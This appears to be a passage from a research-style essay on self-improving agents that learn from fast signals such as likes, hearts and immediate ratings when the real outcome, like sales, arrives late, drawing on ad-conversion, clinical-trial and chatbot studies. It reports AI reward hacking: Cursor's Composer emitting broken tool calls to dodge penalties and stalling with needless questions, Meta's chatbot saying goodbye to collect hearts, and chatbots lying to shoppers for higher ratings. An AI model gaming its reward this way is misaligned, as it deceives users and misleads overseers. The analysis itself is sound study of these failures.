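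The agent usually has to learn $m$ too, and the sales it has seen are a biased sample because the quick ones arrive first. Sales that arrive by day 3 have an average delay of 1.4 days. If the agent took that as the true average, it would estimate that 88% of the sales had already arrived. The model avoids this error by estimating $p$ and $m$ together. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) describes an algorithm for doing this. For each case without a sale, the algorithm estimates the chance that one is still coming. It then refits both parts of the model using those chances as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Even with this method, three days of data can hardly distinguish three sales per 100 with a ten-day delay from six per 100 with a twenty-day delay, so the agent needs some older posts to learn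 the delay from.

The correction also adds no information beyond what is in the log. If the agent always reads its posts on day 3 and corrects perfectly, it needs about 1,530 posts of each style to tell the two apart, compared with 390 if it waits for complete records. Correcting for delay removes the systematic error, but the agent still has fewer recorded sales to learn from than it would if it waited.

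Real delays are less regular than the exponential curve. Yoshikawa and Imai note that they are often periodic and vary from case to case, and their more flexible model predicted purchases better than the exponential one on real data. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) adds that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails and change over time. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, over 58.7% of purchases came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. An exponential curve that matches the first day would put 99.8% of purchases within a week. If the rest are instead spread evenly over thirty days, about a third of all purchases come after the first week.

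How much does it cost to count "not yet" as "no"? Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, tested this at Twitter, on a model that predicts whether a user will click on a video advertisement. Twitter trained the model continuously, because even a five-minute delay in updates could badly hurt its performance. Each advertisement therefore entered the training data at once as a non-click, and entered a second time as a click if the user later clicked. With a true click rate of $p$, every advertisement produces $1+p$ examples, of which $p$ are clicks. The model learns

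$$b = \frac{p}{1+p}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad p = \frac{b}{1-b}$$

recovers the true rate. In a week of live traffic, this correction raised revenue per thousand requests by 54% over the uncorrected model, and a related method that reweights the examples raised it by 55%. Ktena and colleagues warn that this measure can rise merely because a site shows more advertisements, but the rate of paid clicks rose too, by 23%. Each version served only 1% of traffic, and the test ignored advertisers' budgets, so the gain might be smaller in normal operation. It is still good evidence that the mistake can be expensive.

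Twitter's correction would do little for the marketing agent on day 3, though, because it fixes the double counting but doesn't account for sales that are still to come. At three sales per 100 posts, the double counting hardly matters (three in 103 is 2.9%). The correction is enough when a click takes minutes or hours, but not when a sale takes ten days. Chapelle's model does account for the delay, but its results in the same comparison were mixed. On Twitter's data, with a neural network, it improved on always predicting the average rate by 12.1%, compared with 7.8% for the uncorrected model and 13.6% for the best method. On a public set of Criteo purchases, with a simpler predictor, its improvement was 17.32%, almost the same as the uncorrected model's 17.26%.

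All of these systems predict outcomes, but the marketing agent also has to choose what to try. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) extends Chapelle's framework to that problem. According to Ktena and colleagues, the method assumes that the learner already knows how delays are distributed. A company can estimate that distribution from years of sales records, which an agent with a new product doesn't have.

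The loop can reverse much of the damage if it keeps updating the records of old posts. The demonstrations that looked bad on day 3 will have most of their sales on record by day 30, and an agent that recalculates its totals every night will detect the improvement if it made enough demonstrations. But the error will persist if the agent wrote "demonstrations don't sell" into its instructions on day 3 and never checked that lesson against the later sales.

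### Sales without a post, and outcomes without a record

Untraced sales don't distort the ranking if the same share of sales goes untraced for every style, but that share may differ. Someone who buys on impulse probably follows the link in the post, while someone who thinks it over for two weeks is more likely to come back through a search engine or on another device. If two of every three sales from demonstrations arrive without a link, the log shows one sale per 100 for demonstrations instead of three. That matches the rate for provocative posts, so the agent again ranks the two styles by likes. Publishing more posts or waiting longer won't fix this. The later section on tying a late result to the action that caused it covers methods for tracing a sale to a post.

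The agent may also credit the wrong post. If it assigns sales it can't trace to whatever it published last, the style it publishes most often will tend to get the most credit for them.

Outcomes that nobody measures are the hardest to notice, because the log doesn't even have an empty column for them. The marketing agent records sales but not refunds, and likes but not the irritation of readers who scroll past. A style that produces many refunds therefore looks as good as one that produces none. An agent that learns from this log will move towards actions whose bad effects are unmeasured, because those actions look better than they are. (The section on giving the slow outcome the final say covers a related problem, the sparse negative feedback at Netflix.)

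### Composer's unrecorded failures

An agent can avoid counting a missing outcome as a failure by leaving the case out. This is safe when the reason for leaving it out has nothing to do with how the action went. For example, the agent can reasonably ignore all posts less than a week old, but not just the unsold ones, because then every young post left in the data would be a success. If the agent's behaviour determines which cases drop out, training can also teach it to make its failures drop out.

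Cursor ran into this while training Composer, the coding model that it updates from users' reactions as often as every five hours. Cursor first used this method, which it calls real-time reinforcement learning, on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of Tab's reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

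$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should stay silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. Here Cursor gave the missing outcome a value on purpose, and it worked. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users apparently accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Composer does longer tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson and colleagues report results for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, which compare versions on live users. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't include sample sizes or margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code takes longer to measure than whether a user accepted it, and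 it is a more demanding test, although bad code sometimes stays too.

The first fault concerned tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call receives no penalty because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In this illustration, a broken call would then earn −1, so an honest attempt would be the better choice.

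The second, subtler fault was that part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and without intervention the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate. Jackson and colleagues don't explain what the change was.

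A reward of zero for doing nothing made sense for Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But Composer's users had asked for something, so they lost time when Composer asked a needless question, and the reward had no term for that.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes reward hacking, which is earning reward in ways the designer didn't intend, harder to get away with. Nobody in a simulated test objects to a higher score, whereas real users want their work done. If the reward captures what users want, they say, then raising it must improve the model. The argument depends on that condition, and real users help only if their reactions reach the reward or someone who is watching. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their dislike couldn't affect the training. In the second case, Cursor noticed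 the problem because it was monitoring a separate measure, the editing rate.

Longer tasks will make missing outcomes more common. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours or less often. Waiting for their judgements also creates a problem, because the standard method of computing the update assumes that the model being trained produced the data, as Jain explains. Cursor's short cycle keeps that assumption true or nearly so. But if users take a day to respond and Cursor updates the model every five hours, it will have replaced the model several times before the response arrives. Cursor could wait, train on data from an older version, or train on the quick reactions alone. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older version's data is harder and makes the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

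### Sales agents with public accounts

A few people have put language-model agents in charge of selling something and published the results, sometimes in the agent's own voice. The system most like the marketing agent is described in *I Built a 7-Agent AI Marketing Crew*. Guthrie built it to promote a $29-a-month hosting service on X, and one of its agents scored engagement and adjusted the strategy. After three days, the system had posted more than 235 replies and engagement was up 66%, but it had no sign-ups or revenue.

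The replies had almost no way to sell anything, which is a simpler explanation for this than the fast signal taking over. X had suppressed the account after an earlier version of the system posted 133 replies in one day, and the system then stopped mentioning the product until the account recovered. Guthrie later let it mention the product in one reply out of three, and wrote that if a week of this brought no customers, the product, the landing page or the price would be to blame. A week is too short to conclude that. At the same pace, the system would post about 180 replies mentioning the product in that time. If those replies led to one sale per 100, with the marketing agent's ten-day delay, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no sale by the end of the week.

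Austin's agent, which promotes a cheap AI assistant, provides a clearer example of a tie at zero. *My AI brain has been running autonomously for 244 hours straight* reports 30 articles with 47 views in total, and monthly revenue of $4, the same as when the agent started. *I built an autonomous AI agent that's been running for 247 hours*, written three hours of running time later, says in its full title that the agent finally made money. Revenue was still $4, but one article had received two comments from three views. With no change in sales to go on, the post concludes from what it calls a 67% comment rate that honest stories of failure work best, and promises one every day.

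The same agent rewrote its landing page six times and judged each version by a conversion rate that stayed at zero. With only 19 human visitors a day, even a much better page that converted 2% of them would have no sales on about two days out of three.

*I am an autonomous AI agent* (Olivia, 2026) describes an agent that made two sales in ten weeks, worth $54 together. According to the post, both buyers came from an article by way of a code repository, but the shop's records showed both sales as direct visits with no referring page. The post doesn't explain how the agent knew the route. The agent planned to tag every link from then on, which is the right remedy. Olivia also draws a lesson from eight days without a sale despite more articles, but at a rate of two sales in ten weeks, any eight-day stretch has about an 80% chance of having none.

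Sakura, the agent in *My First Business Made €0*, fits the pattern less well because it had almost no fast signal from readers. It published 52 articles and ran 85 rounds of maintenance on a sales funnel that nobody entered, and its 36 posts on the social network Bluesky got no likes. Its metrics counted its own output, and its daily routine required it to publish. A stronger model reviewed the strategy twice a day and correctly warned that not having talked to a single buyer was a bad sign, but the publishing loop never read the reviews.

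These accounts are weak evidence. The figures are self-reported and unaudited, and each post advertises the product or a new one. The explanations of what went wrong come from the same people or agents whose judgement was in question. Above all, most new products sell very little whoever promotes them, and there is no comparison with the same product under an agent that ignored engagement. The logs illustrate how an agent reasons when it has recorded almost no sales, but they can't establish that following engagement lost any sales.

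### A shop that could see its money

A better-documented business agent lost money even though its outcomes were available. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius was told to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work. Claudius could keep notes, including on its balance, but nobody retrained it during the trial.

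Claudius lost money by being responsive to its customers. When employees wanted tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic concludes that Claudius didn't reliably learn from such mistakes.

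The money from a sale was in the account almost at once, so delay explains little here. An agent can have the right outcome in its records and still fail to use it when it sets a price. The trial also gives no sign that Claudius became more generous in response to approval over Slack, which came even faster than the money. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's earlier training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests from the beginning.

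Some of the shop's losses were never recorded. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. The accounts didn't show the $85 it could have made, so an agent that learned only from them could not have learned from the missed sale.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes how weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. Two of the changes Anthropic made did not require Claudius to learn anything from past sales. The inventory system now always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item, so Claudius could see the cost when it set a price. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, and counts this among the changes that helped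 most.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts, but this addition worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Over the same period, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so measuring only discounts would have made the manager look more successful than it was. Refunds and credits gave up the whole price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. The manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

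Project Vend is far better documented than the sales agents' logs, and Anthropic reports many failures by its own model. But the project was not a controlled experiment. During the second phase, Anthropic moved to newer models, rewrote the instructions, added tools and other agents, and opened shops in other cities. Employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for bargains. Any of these changes could have contributed to the rise in profit, and Anthropic suggests that the shop may have made money despite Claudius's management.

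## When a fast signal can stand in for a slow outcome

An agent with almost no sales on record needs another signal to judge its posts. The marketing agent might use likes, because posts with more likes tend to sell more. Suppose that within each style, ten extra likes go with $0.20 more in sales per post, since a post that more people enjoy also reaches more potential buyers. Even then, comparing the two styles by their likes would be a mistake.

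As before, demonstrations average 10 likes and $3 in sales per post, and provocative posts average 50 likes. At $0.20 for every ten, the 40 additional likes should be worth $0.80 a post. But picking an argument also drives away some readers who would have bought, and this costs $2.80 a post. The net effect of provocation is a loss of $2, which leaves $1 per post. As a formula,

$$\text{sales per post} = 2.80 + 0.02L - 2.80P,$$

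where $L$ is the number of likes and $P$ is 1 for a provocative post and 0 for a demonstration.

This is an example of the surrogate paradox. A change can raise a measure that is correlated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, because it also affects the outcome in a way the measure doesn't track. Here, any style that gains 40 likes but drives away buyers worth more than $0.80 will look like an improvement and lose money.

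The correlation across the agent's whole log is no safer to rely on, because it depends on the mix of posts, which the agent's own policy determines. Suppose likes have a standard deviation of 30 within each style. If 5% or 95% of the posts are provocative, ten extra likes go with about $0.15 more in sales. If half are provocative, ten extra likes go with slightly lower sales. So once an agent has drifted to mostly provocative posts, likes and sales will rise together in its log, and the agent may keep writing provocative posts as a result.

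Establishing the relation also takes a lot of data. With sales this rare, the agent would need about 3,200 demonstrations before the link between likes and sales exceeded two standard errors, but it could compare the two styles directly by sales with 780 posts. A stand-in for sales is therefore useful only if the agent can reuse it for many later decisions, or if someone else has already established the link.

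### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial that waits for deaths can take years, while a drug may shrink a tumour or lower blood pressure much sooner. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked when an early measure can replace the true endpoint of a trial. He proposed that a test for a difference between treatments on the early measure must also be a valid test for a difference on the true endpoint. He turned this into a condition about rates:

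$$\lambda_T\{t; S(t), x\} = \lambda_T\{t; S(t)\}.$$

If the true endpoint is death, $\lambda_T$ is the death rate at time $t$ among patients still alive. $S(t)$ is the history of the early measure up to that time, and $x$ is the treatment. The condition means that once the doctor knows the early measure, the treatment tells the doctor nothing more about the patient's risk. For the marketing agent, with sales $Y$, likes $S$ and style $A$ (the action), it becomes

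$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S).$$

The agent could check this by comparing posts with the same number of likes. In the example, a demonstration with 50 likes brings in $3.80 on average and a provocative post with 50 likes brings in $1, so likes fail the test.

Prentice also requires that the early measure predict the outcome, and he has to exclude the unusual case where a treatment changes the measure in ways whose effects on risk exactly cancel out. A measure that meets his conditions can be relied on only to show whether the treatments differ. He chose this limited aim because it is much easier to apply than a criterion about the size of the effect, but an agent choosing between two styles needs at least to know which is better.

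His example of breast cancer screening shows how strict the condition is. The early measure is a diagnosis of advanced cancer, and the endpoint is death from breast cancer. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have very little risk of dying from the disease, and narrow enough that women with the diagnosis have the same risk whether or not they were screened. Similarly, for trial sign-ups to stand in for sales, a sign-up from a provocative post would have to lead to a sale as often as one from a demonstration, and posts without sign-ups would have to produce equally few sales in both styles. If provocative posts attract people who sign up out of curiosity and never pay, sign-ups can't stand in for sales either.

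Whether a measure works as a surrogate can also depend on which treatments are being compared. Prentice thinks blood pressure readings may work as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, likes might be a good guide to the best hour for posting if the hour only affects how many people see the post, but a bad guide to the best tone.

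Few measures are likely to meet the criterion exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. A looser definition is more useful for a self-improving agent: a surrogate is a proxy shown to predict how a change in behaviour will change the slow outcome. The prediction can be imperfect, but it must be about the effects of changes, so a correlation between likes and sales is not enough evidence.

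### The arrhythmia trial

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), drugs improved an early measure, the number of extra heartbeats after a heart attack, but more patients died. Extra heartbeats are a risk factor for sudden death, but before the trial doctors didn't know whether suppressing them would save lives.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They then randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report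 CAST study* (1991) summarises, 63 of 755 patients had died on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo.

The drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* reports that 43 patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo. Non-fatal events such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so they would have given no warning either. In Prentice's terms, the drugs affected survival by some route that bypassed the extra heartbeats. Nobody had identified that route beforehand, and the researchers couldn't explain the extra deaths afterwards. An agent's owner can't count on listing every such route in advance.

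The result applies to two drugs in one group of patients. The researchers tested a third drug, moricizine, in a follow-up trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the findings to heart conditions that CAST had not covered. A surrogate that fails for one change may still work for another, so each change needs its own evidence.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is closer to the marketing agent's situation because a model learned from the fast signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains why the researchers chose hearts. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's replies receive one, but at Meta's scale that is plenty of data. A heart is also clearly positive, and users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to come back.

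The researchers counted a user as retained if the user was active between 8 and 14 days after the first day. They controlled for the amount of activity on the first day and other factors. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. A similar increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and one in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

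The researchers then trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as one of three rewards for the chatbot. The other two rewards, helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
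|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The live test used at least a million prompts for each version, so it is strong evidence that the aggressive version earned more hearts. Both trained versions were more cheerful than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version also said goodbye for no reason. In one example, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

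The goodbyes came from a real pattern in the training data. Users often give a heart as they close a conversation that went well, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the old chatbot, a goodbye was a sign that the user had got what they came for, but the new chatbot could say goodbye even when the conversation hadn't gone well.

The live test measured hearts, not retention, so it is less clear whether the extra hearts did users or Meta any good. Even if hearts caused retention, which a regression like this one can't establish, the effect would be tiny. A 28% rise on a base of 0.1% is 0.028 percentage points. If a ten-point rise increases the odds of retention by 8%, a 0.028-point rise increases them by about 0.02%. The correlation was a sensible reason to prefer hearts to thumbs-up, but it is hardly evidence that a chatbot trained on hearts will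 keep more users.

### Why the relation changes with the policy

A correlation measured under one policy describes the actions that policy took in the circumstances it faced. A new policy can break the correlation in several ways. The new actions may affect the outcome themselves, as provocation does. They may produce the signal without whatever used to come with it, as the goodbyes did. Or something else may have caused both the signal and the outcome. For example, if a popular account sometimes reposts the agent's demonstrations, the reposted ones get more likes and more sales. An agent that learns to beg for likes won't get those sales, because begging doesn't bring in the popular account's followers.

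How far the agent pushes the signal also matters. Neth calls a proxy locally valid if raising it also raises true value near the starting point. For example, making a chatbot friendlier may well make it better up to a point. Neth also shows that pushing a proxy all the way leaves things worse than at the start if the proxy omits something that starts above its minimum value and nothing could make up for losing it entirely. For the marketing agent, that could be readers' trust. If nobody buys from an account they don't trust, an agent that gives up all trust for likes will end up with fewer sales than it began with. Neth suggests stopping when true value starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy, but an agent whose sales take a month to arrive will detect the fall late.

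### A bug that raised revenue

Some fast signals rise because the user is having trouble. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user went up by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these had become more relevant by comparison.

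Bing's executives had long-term goals for its share of all queries and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like progress towards both. Kohavi and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the number of queries into parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether one version is better. Queries per session should fall if users find answers faster, but they also fall if users give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of their criterion, since satisfied users come back more often. They still want more revenue, but not at the expense of sessions.

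The Bing researchers infer the bug's long-term damage rather than measuring it, comparing it to a shop that raises its prices and gradually loses customers. The inference is very plausible for a search engine that gives bad results. They also acknowledge assuming that a better experience will bring in more users per month, because an experiment can't measure this. Revenue is the slow outcome for the marketing agent, but at Bing it was a misleading fast signal. The marketing agent could make Bing's mistake with comments if it left the price out of its posts and counted every question about the price as engagement.

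### Impulsive and considered choices

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a general model of how engagement and satisfaction diverge. In the model, a platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2". System 1 continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 decides whether to visit the platform, and whether to stay when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1. The model counts only system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

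An item is worth $\bar v$ on average to system 2 while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest continues with probability $q$. Each item costs the user $W$, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing. With probability $p$ an item hooks system 1, a property that Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Interest lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and system 1 then keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items that are worth nothing to system 2. The expected session length $T$ and net value $S$ for a user who visits are

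$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $E[S]$ would be negative, system 2 stays away and both are zero.

Suppose $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. With no moreishness ($p = 0$), a session lasts five items and is worth 5 to the user. If the platform raises $p$ to 0.8, sessions grow to nine items and their value falls to 1. At $p = 5/6$, sessions reach ten items and are worth nothing. If $p$ rises any further, the user quits and engagement drops from ten items to zero. But the platform could also have reached nine items by raising $q$ to 8/9 with no moreishness, and those sessions would be worth 9. We can't tell these two cases apart from session length alone.

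In this model, moreishness can benefit the user if more moreish items are also more enjoyable. When $\bar v = 2 + p$, the user's value rises with moreishness at first, peaks at about 6.5 with sessions of about six items, and falls to zero by the time sessions reach fourteen or fifteen. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must be more moreish or hold system 2's interest for longer with less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short one would have been enough.

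The model is a theory of browsing that contains no data, and it assumes that users can predict how much a visit will be worth to them. Still, it fits the marketing agent fairly well, because liking a post takes a moment and paying $100 usually takes some thought. A provocative post can appeal to a reader's impulsive self even when their considered self does not intend to buy.

### When engagement is a good guide

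The same model supports the opposite case. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If $p$ is at most $\alpha$ and every $\bar v$ is within $\beta$ of some $v_0$, the user loses at most

$$2\beta\,E[T^*] + \frac{\alpha(v_0 + \beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $T^*$ is the session length with the best content. For $v_0 = 2$, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.1$ and sessions of five items, the loss is at most 1.1 out of a value of about 5. An agent that only chooses between honest, similar demonstrations may be in this position, and for such an agent the extra data from likes is worth having.

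Most engagement signals probably contain some information about the outcome. Platform experts think short-run and long-run effects rarely conflict, and Meta's researchers found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together. The moderate version gained hearts with only a small loss of helpfulness and no obviously repetitive goodbyes. The failures are a biased sample. Kohavi and colleagues picked the Bing bug as one of five puzzling results from a company that had run thousands of experiments, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen. But none of this shows whether the marketing agent's signal ranks its own options correctly.

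### Testing the signal on past experiments

The best way to find out whether a signal can stand in for a slow outcome is to look at past randomised experiments for which both are now available. Each experiment gives the effect of a change on the signal and its effect on the outcome. If the first predicts the second across many experiments, the signal is a surrogate for the outcome when judging changes of that kind. Randomisation prevents a common cause, such as the popular account's reposts, from creating a false relation between a change and its results. The measured effect on sales includes every route by which the change affects them, so nobody has to know the routes in advance.

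Suppose the marketing agent had an archive of five such experiments, with these true effects per post:

| Change | Likes | Sales predicted at $0.02 per like | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post in the evening | +8 | +$0.16 | +$0.15 |
| Add a photo of the product | +12 | +$0.24 | +$0.30 |
| Post on weekends only | −5 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| End with a teasing question | +15 | +$0.30 | −$0.20 |
| Provoke the reader | +40 | +$0.80 | −$2.00 |

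Likes are a good stand-in for the slow outcome when the agent changes timing or photos, but not when it changes tone. A single line fitted to all five experiments would slope downwards, and the agent would wrongly conclude that it should avoid posting in the evening. The archive is most useful if it contains enough experiments to analyze each kind of change separately.

A single agent posts too little to build this archive on its own. With a baseline of three sales per 100 posts, it would need more than 100,000 posts of each version to detect a gain of $0.15 per post at two standard errors, which would take over fifty years at ten posts a day. Large platforms can build one because they run many experiments on millions of users. The owner of one marketing agent would have to use results from similar products or pool results across many accounts, and then judge how similar those cases are.

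Noise can also make a bad signal look good. If one arm of an experiment gets unusually keen readers by chance, likes and sales will both be higher there, even if the change did nothing. Across many experiments, the two measured effects will then be correlated. One remedy is to split the readers at random and measure the effect on likes in one half and on sales in the other. This problem matters most when real effects are small compared with the noise, as they were in the Zalando archive that Provenzano studied.

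Kleinberg and colleagues suggest user surveys as a quicker check. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues would use them to decide how far to trust engagement rather than as the main target. Surveys help only if users can already judge whether the session did them good, and the next section explains why this is often doubtful.

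Meta ran a test of this form, but with hearts as the outcome. The researchers used the model that predicts hearts to score ten past versions of the chatbot on their replies to 10,000 fixed prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts measured in live tests. The researchers conclude that the predictor can help screen new versions before release, alongside checks for helpfulness and safety, but warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict. The same ten tests could have shown whether versions that gained hearts also kept more users, if Meta had followed the users for long enough.

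None of those ten versions had trained directly on hearts, so the test couldn't show what would happen if one did. The marketing agent has the same gap if its archive contains only changes that people made for reasons other than getting likes. Before the agent relies on likes, its archive should include some changes that an agent made to get more likes, along with their sales a month later. A later section describes algorithms that forecast the slow outcome from early signals, and these need the same kind of check.

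## Approval given before the consequences are known

People who rate an answer as soon as they have read it usually don't know its consequences yet. A shopper who gives a chatbot five stars for recommending a television is rating the television they expect to receive. The rating is therefore partly a forecast, based mostly on what the chatbot said. This makes it worse than an ordinary noisy measurement, because an agent that learns from the rating can increase it by raising the shopper's expectations.

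*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025; published in *Findings of ACL* 2026) makes this argument precise and tests it on chatbots that give shopping advice. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. An honest chatbot says so, and the shopper buys nothing, for a value of 0. A dishonest one claims that the cheapest model has 8K, so the shopper buys it, expecting a value of 1 but getting −1. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the truth if the shopper rates the advice immediately, but a lower one if the shopper rates it after the television arrives.

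In slightly simplified notation, the two ratings are

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s, z)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}[U(s, z)].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K, and $z$ is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. $U$ is how well things turn out for the shopper, and it depends on $z$ because $z$ determines what the shopper buys. An immediate rating uses the shopper's belief $b$ about $s$, which the conversation has shaped, while a hindsight rating uses a prediction $P$ of $s$ based on information $w$ that excludes the conversation.

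### Why a simulated delivery can be enough

Waiting for real deliveries would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice to collect training data is ethically awkward. Liang and colleagues instead use a language model to simulate what happens after the shopper's decision, then show the rater the result before asking for a rating.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it gets the resolution wrong with probability $e$. The lie then earns

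$$-(1-e) + e = 2e - 1,$$

which is below the honest answer's 0 as long as the simulator is right more than half the time. At an error rate of 20%, the lie earns −0.6. The simulator also makes the same errors whatever the chatbot writes, since it never sees the conversation. With immediate ratings, $e$ is in effect the share of shoppers who believe the lie, and training pushes it up.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the rater needs to see. It assumes a rater who picks the better of two options more reliably the further apart they are. If the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, the value still out of sight can distort a comparison by at most

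$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. Take one step per day and rewards between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, thirty days of hindsight reduce the bound from 9 to about 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they reduce it only from 99 to 73, so a month of hindsight guarantees little when distant consequences matter nearly as much as close ones.

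### High ratings for bad purchases

In the shopping experiments, each customer needed one feature and was offered three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask. A larger language model played the customers, decided what to buy and judged which of two chatbots had served it better. Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons. They then measured true utility, which is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the needed feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

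The hindsight was partial, in that buyers learned only whether the product they had bought met their requirement. These are the results for the smaller of the two chatbot models, Llama-2-7B, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
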